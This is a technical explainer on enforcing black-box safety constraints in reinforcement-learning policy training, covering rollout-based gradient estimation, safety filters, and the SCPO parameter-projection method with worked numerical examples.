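# Enforcing safety constraints on reinforcement-learning policies that can only be evaluated by rollouts

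## What does it mean that a safety constraint can only be checked by rollouts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the program receives the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The state then changes, and a number called the reward measures how well that step went for the task. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In most modern systems it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called the policy parameters, usually written θ. Training changes θ a little at a time to increase the rewards. A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, in the real environment or in a simulator.

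Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the reward does not express. A walking robot should cover ground quickly, and it should also stay upright and keep clear of people. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected seven common ways of writing such requirements and showed that all of them fit one form: maximise expected reward, subject to some function of the policy being at most zero. In terms of parameters, and with the sign of the reward flipped, this becomes

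minimise L(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ 0.

Here L is the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. It is often the negative expected reward, but it can also be a measure of the mismatch between the policy and a demonstrator. The function g is the safety metric, and the policy counts as safe when g(θ) ≤ 0. If there are several requirements, g is a list of numbers, and every entry must be at most zero.

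Some constraints can be checked without running the policy. For example, anyone can check that every weight in a network lies between −1 and 1 by looking at the weights. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint explicit when it has a closed-form expression like this, and implicit when the system is too complex for an accurate one. "The robot does not fall over" is implicit. Whether the robot falls depends on the network's weights, θ, through hundreds of steps, and in each step the network maps a state to an action and physics maps the action to a new state. Nobody has the formula for the physics, and *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that in reinforcement learning, experience is the only way to evaluate the probabilities of moving from one state to another. So one fixes θ, runs the policy and scores what happens. A constraint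 is black-box if one can measure its value at a chosen θ but doesn't know its formula or exact gradient.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ, such as a controller's gain, which sets how hard it pushes. Let the loss be L(θ) = −1.5θ, so pushing harder always lowers the loss, and let the safety metric be g(θ) = θ² − 1. The policy is safe when g(θ) ≤ 0, which means θ is between −1 and 1. Whoever trains the policy doesn't have the formula for g and can only pick a θ, run the policy and measure a value for g.

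Training starts at θ = 0.6, where g = 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, so the starting policy is safe by a margin of 0.64. The slope of the loss is −1.5 everywhere, so a gradient descent step with step size 0.4 changes θ by −0.4 × (−1.5) = 0.6. This raw update, the change training would make without a constraint, takes θ to 1.2, where g = 1.44 − 1 = +0.44. The loss improves from −0.9 to −1.8, but the policy becomes unsafe. The best safe policy is at θ = 1, with a loss of −1.5. A constrained method has to replace the raw update with a smaller one, using values of g only from settings of θ at which the policy has been run.

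### Four kinds of safety metric

What g measures varies a good deal, and the kind of metric decides how much a rollout can teach about it.

The most common choice is an expected cumulative cost. Each step of a rollout carries a cost c, for instance 1 when the robot touches a wall and 0 otherwise, and the metric is the average total minus a limit ξ:

g(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] − ξ,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over rollouts, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later costs. A decision problem with a reward to maximise and expected cumulative costs to keep below limits is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. One reason for its popularity, according to Wachi and colleagues, is that the cost has the same mathematical shape as the reward, so the machinery for rewards carries over. The constraint concerns an average, however. A CMDP limit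 permits an occasional terrible rollout if the others are clean enough.

Alternatively, g can be the probability of any violation during a rollout, minus a tolerance δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot whose chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode must stay below a threshold. Two policies can have the same expected cost but very different violation probabilities. Suppose one drone gets stuck against a wall for fifty steps in one rollout out of a hundred, and another touches the wall for a single step in every second rollout. Both average 0.5 steps of contact per rollout, but the first has a collision probability of 1% and the second 50%. The expected number of contact steps is never smaller than the collision probability, so a tight enough cost limit also enforces a probability limit, though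 it can rule out policies that would have met the probability limit. Setting δ to zero gives the strictest version, in which a violation must have probability zero.

Control engineers often want a guarantee for the worst case over a set of starting states. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) addresses this kind of guarantee. Its method, SCPO, shrinks or redirects each raw update to fit inside a region of parameter space estimated to be safe. The system is deterministic, so the same start always leads to the same run. From every state in a certified region, the controller must keep its actions within limits, keep the state inside the region, and reduce an energy-like measure of distance from the target by a set margin. The region contains infinitely many states, so in practice the method checks a finite set of scenarios.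 In the simplest experiment, the policy's output must stay within ±1.4 for every input between −3 and 3, and the constraint is enforced at 64 evenly spaced inputs. Satisfying it at those inputs doesn't guarantee that the output stays within the limits between them, unless there is also a bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

Finally, the constraint can be a pass/fail verdict from an outside judge, either a person or a program whose internals nobody can inspect. The judge watches a rollout and returns one bit, with no per-step costs and no written definition of the safe states. If the judge marks each rollout separately, g is the probability of a fail minus a tolerance. This is mathematically the same as the probability of a violation, with the judge's opinion in place of the safe set. If the judge instead issues a single verdict on the whole policy, however many rollouts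 went into it, g takes only two values, say −1 for a pass and +1 for a fail. It is then flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps.

### A gradient from scores alone

Rollouts always give a value of g. If g is an average, that value is the mean score over N runs of the policy. One run from each starting state gives the exact score for that state if both the policy and the system are deterministic.

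The same rollouts can also be used to estimate the gradient of g, the direction in parameter space in which g rises fastest. This works when the policy is stochastic, meaning that it assigns a probability π(a | s; θ) to each action a in state s and samples an action from those probabilities. The estimate uses the likelihood-ratio method, an old technique from simulation, which Mestres and colleagues write out for any bounded score of a whole trajectory.

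Let τ stand for a rollout and G(τ) for its score, with any limit such as ξ or δ already subtracted, so that g(θ) = E[G(τ)]. The probability of a particular rollout is a product:

p(τ; θ) = η(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀; θ) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁; θ) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The factor η is the probability of the starting state, and the factors P are the unknown transition probabilities of the environment. The metric g(θ) is the sum of G(τ) p(τ; θ) over all possible rollouts (an integral, if states or actions are continuous). The parameters enter only through p, because G scores what happened and does not involve θ. Differentiating, and using the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, one gets

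∇g(θ) = Σ over τ of G(τ) p(τ; θ) ∇log p(τ; θ) = E[ G(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ) ].

Now the logarithm turns the long product into a sum. The terms log η and log P do not contain θ, so their derivatives vanish, and what remains is

∇g(θ) = E[ G(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

The expression in brackets can be computed once a rollout has ended, without knowing the physics, because the score comes from the rollout and the derivatives of the log-probabilities come from the network. Averaging this expression over N rollouts gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, though any single batch may be well off. The proof requires the score to be bounded and log π to be continuously differentiable in θ with a locally bounded gradient. It does not require G to be smooth, or even continuous.

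A pass/fail score is therefore enough to estimate how the failure probability changes with the policy's parameters. In a one-step example, the policy picks action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and action B otherwise, and a judge fails A and passes B. If a fail scores 1 and a pass scores 0, the failure probability is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0. The formula gives the same slope using only verdicts from the judge. It multiplies each rollout's score by the derivative of the log-probability of the action taken, which at θ = 0 is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A rollout with A contributes 1 × 0.5, and a rollout with B contributes 0. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.25.

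A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from the score. The baseline can be any quantity that does not depend on the current action. Because ∇log π averages to zero, subtracting the baseline does not change the mean of the estimate. With a baseline of 0.5 in the two-action case, A contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and B contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so every rollout gives the exact slope. In real problems, a baseline can reduce the noise but does not eliminate it.

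### Where the formula fails or becomes expensive

The formula does not apply to deterministic policies. If the policy gives all its probability to one action, a small change in θ moves that probability to a neighbouring action that previously had none, so ∇log π does not exist. Adding random noise to the actions makes the formula usable, but it also changes the policy. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the derivatives of log π have a typical size proportional to 1/σ, so the gradient estimate gets noisier as σ shrinks. A small σ is still attractive because, as *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) observes, less exploration brings the optimised objective closer to that of the deterministic policy. A common practice is to train with noise and switch it off before deployment, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in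 Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies this practice under constraints. Switching off the noise is delicate when there is a safety constraint, because the deployed policy is not quite the one that met the limit in training.

Worst-case and quantile metrics pose a different difficulty because they are not averages of a fixed score. Estimating the cost from the worst starting state requires finding that state first, and the largest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate the largest true value. A quantile constraint is easier to handle because it can be rewritten as a constraint on an average. "The 95th percentile of the cost is at most c" means the same as "the cost exceeds c with probability at most 5%", and a probability is the average of a 0/1 score. Mestres and colleagues count percentile constraints among those their formulation covers. A worst-case limit can be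 rewritten this way only as "violation has probability zero", which is little help because every safe policy then scores exactly zero with zero slope, however near it is to the boundary.

Lack of access to the policy can also make the formula unusable, because it requires the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities. Someone tuning a sealed controller through a few dials sees its actions but not their probabilities, and has only measured values of g to work with.

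Longer rollouts also make the gradient estimate noisier, because it multiplies one score by a sum over all the steps, where noise accumulates. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) bounds the variance of each component of its gradient estimate for a CMDP cost by C²/N, where N is the number of rollouts and C depends on the rollout length. With hardly any discounting and no baseline, C grows in proportion to n(n + 1)/2 for a rollout of n steps. Going from 10 steps to 100 raises that quantity from 55 to 5,050, so the variance bound rises about 8,400-fold. The actual variance may be far lower.

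Pass/fail scores often give no training signal when one outcome is rare. Suppose a policy fails once in a thousand rollouts, and the score is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. A batch of a hundred rollouts contains no fail about nine times in ten, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero, even though the estimator is unbiased. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the opposite case, where the score is 1 only if every step was safe, so training changes the parameters only after fully safe trajectories. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a small drone and found that the all-or-nothing score "tends to stall learning", which they suspect is because it is sparse. They switched to a per-step cost that also rises gradually as the state nears the edge of the safe set.

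### Perturbing the parameters instead

When the likelihood-ratio formula is unavailable, finite differences, the oldest method, can still estimate the slope from values of g. The method measures g slightly above and slightly below the current θ and divides the change in g by the distance between the two points. In the one-parameter example at θ = 0.6, with a shift h of 0.1, the values are g(0.7) = −0.51 and g(0.5) = −0.75. Their difference, 0.24, divided by 0.2 gives 1.2, which is the true slope 2θ. The match is exact because this g is quadratic. In general, a large h biases the estimate, while a small h magnifies measurement noise by a factor of 1/h. The number of parameters is a bigger problem, because a gradient over d parameters takes 2d measurements of g. Even a small network of 10,000 parameters needs 20,000 measurements for a single gradient, and each may itself be an average over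 many rollouts.

Random perturbation gets by with two measurements. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, analyse the version in which one draws a random direction u of length 1, runs the policy at θ + hu and at θ − hu, and forms

d · [ g(θ + hu) − g(θ − hu) ] / (2h) · u.

One such estimate is very rough, but the average over directions equals the gradient of a smoothed metric, whose value at θ is the average of g over a ball of radius h around θ. For g(θ) = θ² − 1, the smoothed metric is θ² − 1 + h²/3, which has the same slope and a slightly higher value. Smoothing is useful where g has corners. For example, a worst-case metric has a corner where a different starting state becomes the worst.

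A finite-difference estimate can get some information even from a single pass/fail verdict on each whole policy. Suppose the verdict is −1 (safe) for θ up to 1 and +1 (unsafe) above that. At θ = 0.6 with h = 0.1, both perturbed policies pass and the estimated slope is zero. With h = 0.5, the policy at θ = 0.1 passes and the one at θ = 1.1 fails, so the estimated slope is 2, but detecting the boundary required running an unsafe policy.

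Whether to perturb parameters or actions depends on the number of policy parameters d, the action dimension p and the number of steps H. For an unconstrained objective, Vemula and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples needed to reach a point where the squared gradient norm is at most ε. The bound grows as d²/ε³ when parameters are perturbed and as p²H⁴/ε⁴ when actions are. Random actions are therefore favoured for large networks, and random parameters for long horizons. Consistent with this, random actions did better in their experiments at classifying handwritten digits with a convolutional network, while random parameters gained the advantage on simulated control tasks as the horizon grew. These results are for minimising a single loss, and they do not translate directly into the number of rollouts needed to keep a constraint.

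The two techniques are related. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* describes parameter-based exploration, which draws a policy's parameters at random from a distribution, called a hyperpolicy, and runs a typically deterministic policy with them. The likelihood-ratio derivation still applies, with the density of the drawn parameters in place of the action probabilities, and it requires no access to the policy's internals. It estimates a gradient for the average over all the policies that might be drawn, and that average can satisfy the limit even when some of those policies break it.

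It may therefore be possible to estimate the gradient of a black-box constraint, and this affects how methods should be compared. Cao and colleagues define their setting as one where only pointwise values of g are available. They compare SCPO with a penalty method that uses the gradient of g, and remark that the comparison is not fully fair because their setting excludes such gradients, whether exact or estimated as in the constrained methods CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. This restriction makes sense for their deterministic controllers. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, start with similarly little information. Neither the values of their constraints nor the gradients are readily available, so they estimate both from recorded episodes. The environment is equally opaque in the two papers, but the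 second uses a stochastic policy and a metric that is an expectation. When both conditions hold and the log-probabilities are accessible, a zeroth-order method, which uses only measured values of g, discards information that its rollouts already contain.

### Which policies have to be safe

Training runs more policies than it keeps. A trial policy is one we run only to measure its safety or performance. An accepted policy replaces the current policy in training. The final policy is the last accepted policy, which goes into use.

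In the one-parameter example, learning that g(1.2) = +0.44 requires running the policy at θ = 1.2. If training then rejects that policy and moves to θ = 0.9, where g = −0.19, both accepted policies, θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.9, are safe, even though the trial was not. If training instead accepts θ = 1.2 and a later correction brings θ back to 1, the final policy is safe, but an accepted one was not. An unsafe trial uses computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it can cause the accident that the constraint was supposed to prevent.

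Cao and colleagues guarantee that all intermediate policies remain safe, but this applies only to accepted policies. Their algorithm measures g at the raw update before projecting it, so in the example it would run the policy with θ = 1.2. It then measures the projected candidate, and if that fails, it tightens its assumptions and tries again.

When likelihood-ratio estimates use rollouts from the current policy, as in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they don't require running any other policy. "Anytime" there means that every iterate satisfies the constraint with a prescribed confidence. Training runs only the iterates, so every policy it runs has this guarantee. Finite differences lose this property near the boundary because they also run perturbed policies. At θ = 0.95 the current policy is safe, but a shift of 0.1 runs a policy at θ = 1.05, which violates the constraint, with g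 at about +0.10.

The literature does not always make these distinctions. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after convergence, and in their table CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have neither guarantee. A guarantee "during training" may or may not cover trial policies. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the strictest reading, in which the constraints must hold with probability one even during learning, so no unsafe trial is allowed. Offline training uses a fixed set of recorded data and avoids the issue because it runs no policy in the environment. But it also provides no new measurements of g until the final policy is deployed or tested separately.

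## How can an update be projected onto a safe region of parameter space?

Projection replaces a proposed point with the nearest one in an allowed set. In the one-parameter example, it would change the proposed θ = 1.2 to θ = 1. But finding the nearest safe point requires knowing the safe set, which is unknown when the constraint is a black box. One alternative is to project something whose allowed set is easier to describe, such as the policy's actions or the frequencies with which it visits states and takes actions.

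### Projecting the actions

An action projection, also called a safety filter, works while the policy runs. In each state s the policy proposes an action π(s), and the filter replaces it by the solution of

minimise ‖a − π(s)‖² over all actions a in the safe set A(s).

Projecting an action requires knowing the safe set A(s), which may contain only actions after which some controller can still keep the system safe at every later step. A car close to a wall, for example, might be able to accelerate for another tenth of a second without hitting it but then be unable to stop in time, so A(s) must exclude that acceleration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) describes how to construct such a set with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead using a model. The planner bounds all the states that the real system could reach,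 given the uncertainty in the model, and accepts an action only if some continuation satisfies the constraints everywhere within that bound. This protects every step, including those during training, but it requires a model with known error bounds, which a metric that can only be measured at the end of a rollout doesn't supply.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the safe set from a second policy. They first train this backup policy to return the system quickly to a small region where a simple linear controller is provably safe. A layer at the end of the main policy then simulates the backup policy from the current state and restricts the action so that a safe return remains possible. The backup policy needs no proof of its own, because the simulation shows whether it returns the system to that region. The simulation has to be accurate,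 so the guarantee is limited to systems with known, deterministic dynamics. The largest system they tested was a quadrotor with a 10-dimensional state.

Filters also interfere with learning, because the safe action nearest to the best action may not be the best safe action. Suppose an action has two components, its cost is (a₁ − 1)² + 4(a₂ − a₁)², and only actions with a₁ ≤ 0 are safe. Without the constraint, the lowest-cost action is (1, 1), with a cost of 0. The filter replaces it with the nearest safe action, (0, 1), which has a cost of 5, although (0, 0) is also safe and has a cost of 1. For methods that learn a cost for each action, Gros and colleagues therefore recommend minimising that learned cost directly over the safe set. For policy-gradient methods, they derive corrections that remove the bias a filter introduces.

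Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem, action aliasing, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. All unsafe actions on a line perpendicular to the boundary of A(s) project to the same safe action and earn the same reward. If training treats the filter as part of the environment, the learned value function is flat along that line, so it gives no gradient to move the policy back towards the safe set. If training differentiates through the filter as part of the policy, the derivative along the line is zero. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Without a penalty, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but adding one made that approach match or outperform the other in a range of environments.

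Even a well-trained policy of this kind may still propose unsafe actions. The system is safe because the filter keeps running, and the parameters themselves have not been certified as safe.

### Projecting state-action frequencies

In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, a table q can describe a policy, where the entry qₕ(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h. The expected cumulative cost is the sum of qₕ(s, a) · cₕ(s, a) over all entries. This sum is linear in q, so the safe tables form a convex set with flat sides. When the transition probabilities are known, *Broximal Gradient Descent* (2026) writes this set as linear equations that match the flow into each state to the flow out of it, plus linear inequalities for the safety limits. Dividing qₕ(s, a) by its sum over actions recovers the policy.

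Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to unknown transitions and costs. Their algorithm, CSTRL, estimates both from rollouts, with error margins. It shifts the frequencies towards higher reward, then projects them onto the closest frequencies that could be safe given the data. It measures closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

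Since this projection relies on an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost, CSTRL next computes a pessimistic upper bound on that cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm chooses randomly at the start of each episode between the projected policy and a known safe one. Suppose the limit is 1.0, the known policy costs 0.5 and the bound for the projected policy is 1.5. CSTRL then picks the known policy with probability 0.5, which keeps the expected cost over the random choice to at most 1.0, though the projected policy alone might still exceed the limit.

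Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method never violates the constraints during learning, given a strictly safe policy whose costs are known. The method is limited by its table, which needs an entry for every combination of state, action, next state and step. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps needs a billion entries, and a robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many.

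### Projecting the parameters

The set of safe parameters can have any shape, so methods use a simpler region inside it that contains a policy already known to be safe.

Sometimes one can compute a safe region without rollouts. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) assumes a function that labels a state-action pair unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The method lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, and looks for a large box of weights, with one interval per weight, such that the network's preferred action is safe in every listed state. It proves this for the whole box by propagating the intervals through the network layer by layer. When the policy later learns a new task, training projects the weights back into the box after every gradient step by clipping each one to its interval, which takes almost no computation. However, the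 interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box. The experiments were on small grid worlds. The method also needs labels for single actions, and a requirement such as "the robot does not fall over within a thousand steps" is hard to translate into such labels.

SCPO, the method of Cao and colleagues, does without labels. It estimates a safe region from measured values of g and estimates it afresh around each accepted policy. For this it needs a safe policy to start from, which it gets from a backup controller, a simple controller already known to be safe. The policy is the sum

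π(s; θ) = π_backup(s) + φ(s; θ),

where φ is a neural network whose final layers start with all weights and biases at zero. At the start of training φ therefore outputs zero, and the policy acts exactly like the backup controller. Cao and colleagues took the idea from LoRA, a technique for fine-tuning large language models that adds small trainable modules to a frozen model and starts them at zero. Unlike a filter, the backup controller doesn't take over in emergencies. It contributes to every action, and the network learns corrections to it.

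### From smoothness to a safe region

How far can θ move from a safe policy before g becomes positive? Measured values alone cannot answer this, since g could jump anywhere between two measurements. SCPO assumes that it doesn't. For each entry of g there is a smoothness constant ℓ such that, for every change Δθ no longer than some radius r,

| g(θ + Δθ) − g(θ) − ∇g(θ)·Δθ | ≤ (ℓ/2) ‖Δθ‖².

The left-hand side is the error of a linear approximation, and the assumption is that this error grows at most with the square of the step. It follows that

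g(θ + Δθ) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δθ + (ℓ/2) ‖Δθ‖².

Any step that makes the right-hand side zero or less leads to a safe policy. Completing the square shows that these steps form a ball with centre −∇g(θ)/ℓ and squared radius ‖∇g(θ)‖²/ℓ² − 2g(θ)/ℓ. The ball grows with the current safety margin and shrinks as ℓ rises. With several constraints, the region is the intersection of their balls, which is still convex. SZO-QQ, an earlier zeroth-order method, also uses such local quadratic approximations.

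SCPO looks for the point in the safe region nearest to the raw update Δθ_raw = −η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Up to a constant, the squared distance to the raw update divided by 2η equals ∇L(θ)·Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/(2η), so the nearest safe step is also the safe step that minimises the linearised loss plus a penalty on its squared length.

The formula for the ball contains ∇g, which SCPO doesn't have, and the search runs over as many dimensions as there are weights. SCPO deals with both difficulties by keeping a bank of recent updates. The matrix D holds the updates Δθ₁, …, Δθₘ as columns, with the raw update last, and G holds the values gᵢ = g(θ + Δθᵢ) measured for them. The search then covers only combinations of the columns,

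Δθ = Dξ = ξ₁Δθ₁ + … + ξₘΔθₘ,

where ξ is a short list of weights, which may be negative.

For such a combination one needs only the slope of g along each column, and the measurements nearly provide it. Applying the smoothness assumption to the cached update Δθᵢ gives

∇g(θ)·Δθᵢ = gᵢ − g(θ), with an error of at most (ℓ/2) ‖Δθᵢ‖².

The error can have either sign, and so can ξᵢ, so the worst case for column i is |ξᵢ| times the error bound. Adding up the columns and substituting into the quadratic bound yields the constraint that SCPO enforces:

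g(θ) + Σᵢ ξᵢ (gᵢ − g(θ)) + (ℓ/2) Σᵢ |ξᵢ| ‖Δθᵢ‖² + (ℓ/2) ‖Dξ‖² ≤ 0.

The first two terms are a linear prediction from measured values. The third allows for error in the measured slopes, and the fourth for the curvature of g along the new step. Every quantity except ℓ is known. Minimising ‖Dξ − Δθ_raw‖² under this constraint is a convex quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), which standard solvers handle efficiently.

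The size of the optimization problem depends on the number of stored updates and the number of constraints. The parameters enter only through the inner products between columns of D, so for a network with a million weights and a bank of ten updates, the solver works with ten unknowns and a ten-by-ten table. CPO, by contrast, takes its constrained step in the full parameter space. SCPO can only move along directions in the bank, but this restriction also saves rollouts because SCPO reuses earlier measurements instead of perturbing every weight as finite differences do.

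### The algorithm

Each round starts at an accepted policy with g(θ) ≤ 0. SCPO rolls this policy out, computes the gradient of the loss and forms the raw update, which it shortens to length r if necessary. It then runs the policy with the raw update applied, measures g over the chosen scenarios and adds the result to the bank, dropping the oldest entry when the bank is full. Next it solves the QCQP, which projects the raw update onto the convex set of steps that satisfy the constraint. Because this set always contains the zero step, the solution is never longer than the raw update and so stays within the radius r. The cached updates must also lie within r for their error allowances to hold.

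The solution is only a candidate, so the revised algorithm runs that policy and measures g. If every entry is at most zero, SCPO accepts the policy. Otherwise it treats ℓ as too small, multiplies it by a factor κ greater than 1 and solves the QCQP again. The first version of the paper mentioned raising ℓ whenever measurements contradicted it, but its pseudocode had no such check.

The check is needed because ℓ is unknown. The first version's initial guess for ℓ was the steepest slope between any two measured points, which Cao and colleagues call an optimistic lower bound. This guess can be far off because a slope measures how fast g changes, whereas ℓ bounds how fast the slope of g changes. A bad guess leads to extra evaluations, but the check still rejects any policy that measured unsafe. When the measurements are exact, the safety of accepted policies therefore depends on the check, and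 the quadratic bound is used to propose good candidates.

After accepting a step, SCPO recentres the bank by subtracting the step from every column of D. Each column then leads from the new θ to the same policy as before, so the measured values in G remain valid without new rollouts.

A round therefore takes at least two evaluations of g, each over all the scenarios in the constraint.

### The one-parameter example

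In the example, θ = 0.6, g(θ) = −0.64, and the raw update of 0.6 leads to θ = 1.2, where g = +0.44. The true smoothness constant is 2, because the slope 2θ changes at rate 2. Suppose SCPO uses this value and the bank holds only the raw update. The measured difference is 0.44 − (−0.64) = 1.08, and the squared length of the update is 0.36. For positive ξ the constraint becomes

−0.64 + 1.08ξ + 0.36ξ + 0.36ξ² ≤ 0, or 0.36ξ² + 1.44ξ − 0.64 ≤ 0.

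The largest solution is ξ ≈ 0.404. The step is 0.404 × 0.6 ≈ 0.242, and the new policy has θ ≈ 0.842 with g ≈ −0.29. This policy is safe but leaves much of the margin unused. With the true gradient of 1.2, the constraint on the step Δθ would be −0.64 + 1.2Δθ + Δθ² ≤ 0. The largest step that satisfies it is 0.4, which would put the policy exactly on the boundary at θ = 1.

The loss of 0.158 comes from counting the curvature twice. The true slope contributes 0.72 to the measured difference of 1.08, and curvature contributes the remaining 0.36. SCPO cannot separate the two, so it adds another 0.36 to allow for curvature and uses a slope twice as steep as the true one.

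Simple backtracking, which halves the raw update until the measured policy is safe, does better than SCPO in this example. It tries θ = 1.2 and rejects it, then tries θ = 0.9, where g = −0.19, and accepts it. Each method measures two policies, one of them unsafe, but backtracking ends with a loss of −1.35, compared with about −1.26 for SCPO. Backtracking also doesn't need a smoothness constant or a solver.

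SCPO improves when the bank contains more than the raw update. Suppose the bank also holds an update of 0.1, with g(0.7) = −0.51. The allowance for this short step is only 0.01, so the estimated slope is (0.13 + 0.01)/0.1 = 1.4 instead of 2.4, and the projection reaches θ ≈ 0.963.

The acceptance check guards against setting ℓ too low. Suppose SCPO uses the same bank but starts with ℓ = 0.5. The two measurements then contradict the assumed smoothness, because g rises much faster between 0.7 and 1.2 than this ℓ allows. Because of this contradiction, the solver can make the constraint allow the whole raw update by giving the two updates large weights of opposite sign. The check rejects the resulting candidate, θ = 1.2. With κ = 2, ℓ rises to 1 and the same thing happens. Raising ℓ to 2 removes the contradiction, and SCPO accepts θ ≈ 0.963.

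A second round from θ ≈ 0.842, using the bank without the small update, shows the effect of recentring. In the first version of the algorithm, the bank also stores the starting policy as an update of zero. This makes no difference in the first round, but after recentring it becomes an update of −0.242 with g = −0.64, pointing back to θ = 0.6. Because g curves upwards, the slope estimated from this backward update is too shallow. If g is quadratic and ℓ is right, the error allowance corrects this exactly. SCPO gives the backward update a weight of about −0.65 and reaches θ = 1.

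Halving is slower in its second round. Starting from θ = 0.9, it tries 1.5, 1.2 and 1.05, all unsafe, before it accepts 0.975. Over both rounds, SCPO runs two unsafe policies and halving runs four. No real metric would make it this easy to hit the boundary exactly, but reusing old measurements is an advantage even without an exact hit.

### When no shorter step is safe

Backtracking fails if the current policy is already on the boundary of the safe region and the raw update points out of it. Suppose a policy has two parameters and g(θ) = ‖θ‖² − 1, so that the safe policies fill a disc of radius 1. Let the current policy be θ = (1, 0), where g = 0, and let the raw update be (0.1, 0.3). Most of this update runs along the boundary, where there is room to improve, but it also points slightly outwards. Scaling it by a factor t gives g = 0.2t + 0.1t², which is positive for every t above zero, so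 halving the step never makes it safe.

Suppose the bank also holds the update (−0.2, 0), which leads to the policy (0.8, 0) with g = −0.36. The raw update leads to (1.1, 0.3) with g = +0.30. The squared lengths of the two updates are 0.04 and 0.10, so with ℓ = 2 and positive weights the constraint is

−0.36ξ₁ + 0.30ξ₂ + 0.04ξ₁ + 0.10ξ₂ + ‖Dξ‖² ≤ 0.

In terms of the step (x, y), this simplifies to x² + y² + 1.6x + 0.8y ≤ 0, which is a disc with centre (−0.8, −0.4) and radius 0.894. The current policy, at (0, 0) in these coordinates, lies on its edge. The point of the disc nearest to (0.1, 0.3) is about (−0.094, 0.149). SCPO reaches this point with a weight of 0.72 on the cached update and 0.50 on the raw one. The new policy is about (0.906, 0.149), with g ≈ −0.157.

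The policy therefore moves inwards and sideways at once, which no scaling of the raw update could achieve. To first order, the step gains 35% of the loss reduction predicted for the full raw update. With the true gradient of g, the projection would move the policy to about (0.965, 0.263), on the boundary, and gain 75%. A plain average of the two updates would move it to (0.95, 0.15), which is safe and gains 40%, slightly more than SCPO. But the margins and directions will be different in the next round, and a plain average would still use the same weights, whereas the QCQP recalculates them each round for all the constraints together.

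The cached update provided the direction back into the disc. Without it, SCPO's best choice at (1, 0) would be ξ = 0, and training would stall just as it does with backtracking. Cao and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that the projection doesn't generate new directions for improvement. Recent raw updates in the bank tend to point in directions that reduce the loss, and near a boundary all of these may lead out of the safe region. One could add random directions to the bank, but this would require running more trial policies close to the boundary, where about half of all small perturbations are unsafe.

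## What has been proved and tested for this projection?

Cao and colleagues prove that every policy SCPO accepts is safe, that every nonzero step can lower the loss, and that with suitable constraints the controlled system settles at its target. The proofs are short but rely on assumptions that can be hard to satisfy, and some of these assumptions fail in the paper's own experiments.

### Safety by induction

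The safety argument is an induction that starts with the backup controller, which is assumed to be safe. If the current policy is safe, the zero step satisfies SCPO's constraint, so the QCQP has a solution. If ℓ is also large enough, any solution gives another safe policy, and the next round starts from that policy.

It is hard to know whether ℓ is large enough. SCPO's first guess is the steepest slope between any two measured points, and its accuracy depends on the units of the parameters, which are arbitrary. In the one-parameter example with updates of 0.1 and 0.6 in the bank, the steepest slope is 1.9, between θ = 0.7 and θ = 1.2, which happens to be close to the true smoothness constant of 2. If the same parameter is expressed in units ten times as large, so that 0.6 becomes 0.06, the policy is unchanged and the steepest slope becomes 19. But the true constant becomes 200, because curvature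 scales with the square of the unit, so the guess is now too low by a factor of about ten.

With ℓ = 19, the solver allows the whole raw update. The first version's pseudocode has no acceptance check, so it would accept the policy at the old θ = 1.2, even though it measured g = +0.44 there earlier in the same round. The revision rejects this policy. It then doubles ℓ each time (κ = 2), rejects again at ℓ = 38 and ℓ = 76, and at ℓ = 152 accepts a policy equivalent to θ ≈ 0.98, where g ≈ −0.03.

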